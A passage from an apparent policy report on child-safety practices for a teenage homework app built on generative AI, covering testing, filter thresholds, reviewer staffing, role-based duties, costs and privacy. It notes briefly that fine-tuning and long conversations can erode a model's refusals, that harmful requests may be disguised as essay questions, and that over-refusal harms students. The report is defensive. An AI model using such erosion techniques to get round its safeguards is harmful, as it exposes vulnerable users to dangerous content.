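The company can't screen data that another developer has already used. It can ask Thorn's model-card questions and choose a different model if the answers are poor. It can also screen the licensed textbooks and drawings it adds. It must test the model again after training on them, because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

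The tests pair requests the app should answer with requests it should refuse. It should discuss the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*, explain contraception and answer questions about the Holocaust, but refuse a request for a suicide method disguised as an essay question. Some tests should run for a hundred messages or more, since safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Even if 300 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

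The table sets out the other decisions. Under "maintain", the company does the work after launch but has to prepare it beforehand.

| Stage and practice | Decision | Owner | Record | What stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop: written content policy | Allow sex education and literature about suicide; ban sexual images and role-play | Safety lead | Policy with examples of borderline requests | Two employees disagree on more than 10 of 100 test cases |
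| Develop: training-data screening | Use licensed sources only; match every image against hash lists | Machine-learning engineer | Sources, dates and matches | An unscreened source or an unreported match |
| Develop: adversarial testing | Run 300 requests to refuse and 300 to answer, after every model change | Safety lead, with an outside tester | Prompts, answers and fixes | Any nudity or suicide method, or refusal of more than 5% of proper questions |
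| Develop: labelling | Add a visible label, a watermark and an origin record | Product lead | Results after cropping and screenshots | An exported picture with no surviving mark |
| Deploy: filtering | Set a lower threshold for self-harm than for other categories | Machine-learning engineer | Thresholds and error rates | A missing crisis message, or more flags than reviewers can read |
| Deploy: account-level enforcement | Review repeated flags over 30 days; warn before suspending, except in severe cases | Safety lead | Each action and its reason | Staff can't see earlier flags on an account |
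| Deploy: reporting and appeal | Open a public form; answer appeals within five working days | Support manager, who doesn't decide suspensions | Reports, replies and reversals | A trial report from a non-user gets no answer within a day |
| Maintain: referral and signal sharing | Agree when to contact police, child-protection bodies or the model's developer | Chief executive, with a lawyer | What the company sent, to whom and why | Nobody on call knows the procedure |
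| Maintain: transparency reporting | Publish flags, suspensions and successful appeals twice a year | Chief executive | The counts behind each figure | The logs can't produce the figures |
| Maintain: reviewer welfare | Limit exposure, pay for counselling and set no quotas | Support manager | Hours of exposure, but no counselling notes | The rota works only if people exceed the limit |

The company doesn't have to create all of this paperwork from scratch. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* is one of several guides that accompany a reporting template. IEEE's *The Child Wellbeing Assessment Schema* (2026) covers topics the ten practices leave out, such as checking users' ages and involving the people a product affects.

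A threshold alone isn't enough for handling self-harm. The app can show a crisis message automatically, but if a student keeps writing about wanting to die, it should stop the homework conversation, encourage the student to contact someone they trust, and alert a trained person. The company has to decide in advance when that person would contact a parent or school. Contacting a parent could endanger a student who is being abused at home, so the app shouldn't email parents automatically.

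### Who reads the flags

At a million requests a day, the lower threshold from the earlier filter example would produce 10,940 flags a day, most of them wrong. If one person can review 400 flags a day, the company would need 28 reviewers, more than its entire staff. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week would raise that to about 39.

A reviewer who handles four hundred flags a day also has only 72 seconds for each one in an eight-hour shift without breaks, which may be enough for a rude joke but not for a long conversation about self-harm. The company has to change the threshold, the rule for what people review, or the size of the launch.

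| Review rule | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, people read every flag | 10,940 | 28 |
| The same, with 200 reviews per person to limit exposure | 10,940 | 55 |
| Higher threshold, people read every flag | 1,799 | 5 |
| People read flags above the higher threshold and 5% of those between the two | 2,256 | 6 |
| Lower threshold, launch to 5% of users | 547 | 2 |

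Using two thresholds is better than using the higher one alone, which would miss more policy-breaking requests. The 9,141 flags between the thresholds get an automatic response, such as a crisis message or a request to rephrase, and reviewers read a sample to check that the response is suitable. Only about 1.6% of those flags would be correct, so automatic suspension would be unfair.

The company should start with 5% of users, as Mistral typically does when it releases a model. Two people can read every flag from that many users, and after a few weeks the company will know how many flags its own students produce. A homework app may have fewer policy-breaking requests than the example assumes. If it has more, the company can delay the wider launch until the reviewers can keep up.

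### How duties differ by role

A large laboratory could easily hire 28 reviewers. The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* found that trust-and-safety teams ranged from 10 people to 40,000. But a laboratory may handle hundreds of millions of requests, so it also has to automate most decisions. It also has difficulty getting many teams to apply the same rules. It can release a model first to its own staff, then to selected customers, and finally to everybody, as Anthropic reports doing.

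An open-weight developer can't recall a model after releasing it, so its conditions for stopping a launch should be stricter. Before release, it should try to remove its own safeguards by fine-tuning the model, and those tests have to stay within the law. If the model then produces CSAM, the developer should keep the weights private and offer the model only as a hosted service. It can also publish a filter for careful users such as the homework company.

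If the homework company used a laboratory's model through an API, it would have less to build. The laboratory would screen the main training data and might run its own filters. The company would still have to test its finished app, and it would have to tell the laboratory that its users are teenagers.

| Practice | Large laboratory running its own model | Developer releasing open weights | Deployer using an API |
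|---|---|---|---|
| Written content policy | Sets rules for users and business customers | Sets licence terms it can seldom enforce | Adds rules for its own audience |
| Training-data screening | Screens all data | Screens all data and separates children from adult sexual content | Screens any examples it adds |
| Adversarial testing | Tests the model and its own products | Also tests after removing safeguards | Tests the finished product |
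| Filtering | Runs filters on requests and answers | Publishes a filter with the model | Switches filters on and sets thresholds |
| Labelling | Marks output and offers a way to check it | Builds a watermark into the model | Preserves marks when users export files |
| Account-level enforcement | Looks across users and customers | Can't do this for downloaded copies | Acts on individual users |
| Reporting and appeal | Accepts reports about customers' apps too | Accepts reports about the model | Answers its users and forwards faults in the model |
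| Referral and signal sharing | Has staff for urgent cases | Reports illegal data and warns hosting sites | Agrees with the laboratory who reports what |
| Transparency reporting | Counts action against users and customers | Publishes test results | Publishes figures for its product |
| Reviewer welfare | Covers employees and contractors | Covers data labellers and red teamers | Covers its own and outsourced reviewers |

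The greatest risk with an API is that the company providing it and the company using it each expect the other to act. Their contract should therefore state who contacts whom about a teenager in danger, and how quickly, and the two companies should test this procedure before launch.

### Costs and possible remedies

Money is the most obvious cost. Civitai reported spending about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll on moderation tools, and Invoke reported spending $244,000 on research time and tools. The UK government found that most small and medium-sized digital companies spent between $1 million and $5 million on trust and safety.

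Civitai is a poor guide to what a homework app would cost, because it hosts image models that strangers upload. The homework company has already avoided much of the expense by refusing to edit photographs. It can also use free filters and hire outside reviewers. Content moderation is the trust-and-safety work that companies most often outsource, but outsourcing is a fair way to save money only if the contract gives reviewers the same limits and counselling that employees would get. A company that still can't afford to review serious flags should serve fewer users until it can.

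Such costs may favour large companies and leave students with fewer products to choose from. It is therefore reasonable to let small companies use simpler tools, and to share cleaned datasets and hash lists so that each company doesn't have to repeat the work. The concern is a weaker reason to let small companies skip the practices, because a teenager in distress needs the same help from a small app as from a large one.

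Privacy is harder to protect by spending more money. Most of the flagged messages that reviewers read would be harmless ones from teenagers. The higher threshold would cut the number of these messages by about 90%. The company can also hide names until a reviewer needs them, delete ordinary flags after 30 days and keep for longer only what the law requires. Account-level detection still means keeping some record of what students wrote, and a policy that claimed otherwise would be misleading.

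Thorn suggests that services with high-risk features, such as image generation or uploads, require users to log in, and it lists identity documents among the details they could collect. Collecting these details would give the police better information about offenders. For a homework app, it would also create a store of children's identity documents that could be stolen, so a login through the student's school seems better.

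Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook, because a student who doesn't get an answer may just leave. Thorn accepts that removing too much training data can make a model less capable, but the techniques it suggests to address this, such as "bootstrapped learning", would be little help to a team of 20. Hopkins said his open-source partners were considering removing all images of children from their training data, which would make abuse images much harder to generate but would also prevent people from using the model to illustrate a children's book.

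The homework app can avoid that loss by allowing cartoon children, provided its tests show that nobody can turn them into sexual images. It can't avoid every mistake, and its filter may block a question about contraception or a student's account of abuse at home. A refusal could hurt these students most. Refusals on sensitive subjects therefore need a separate check, because the app could refuse every question about sexual health and still stay under the overall limit of 5% on refused questions.
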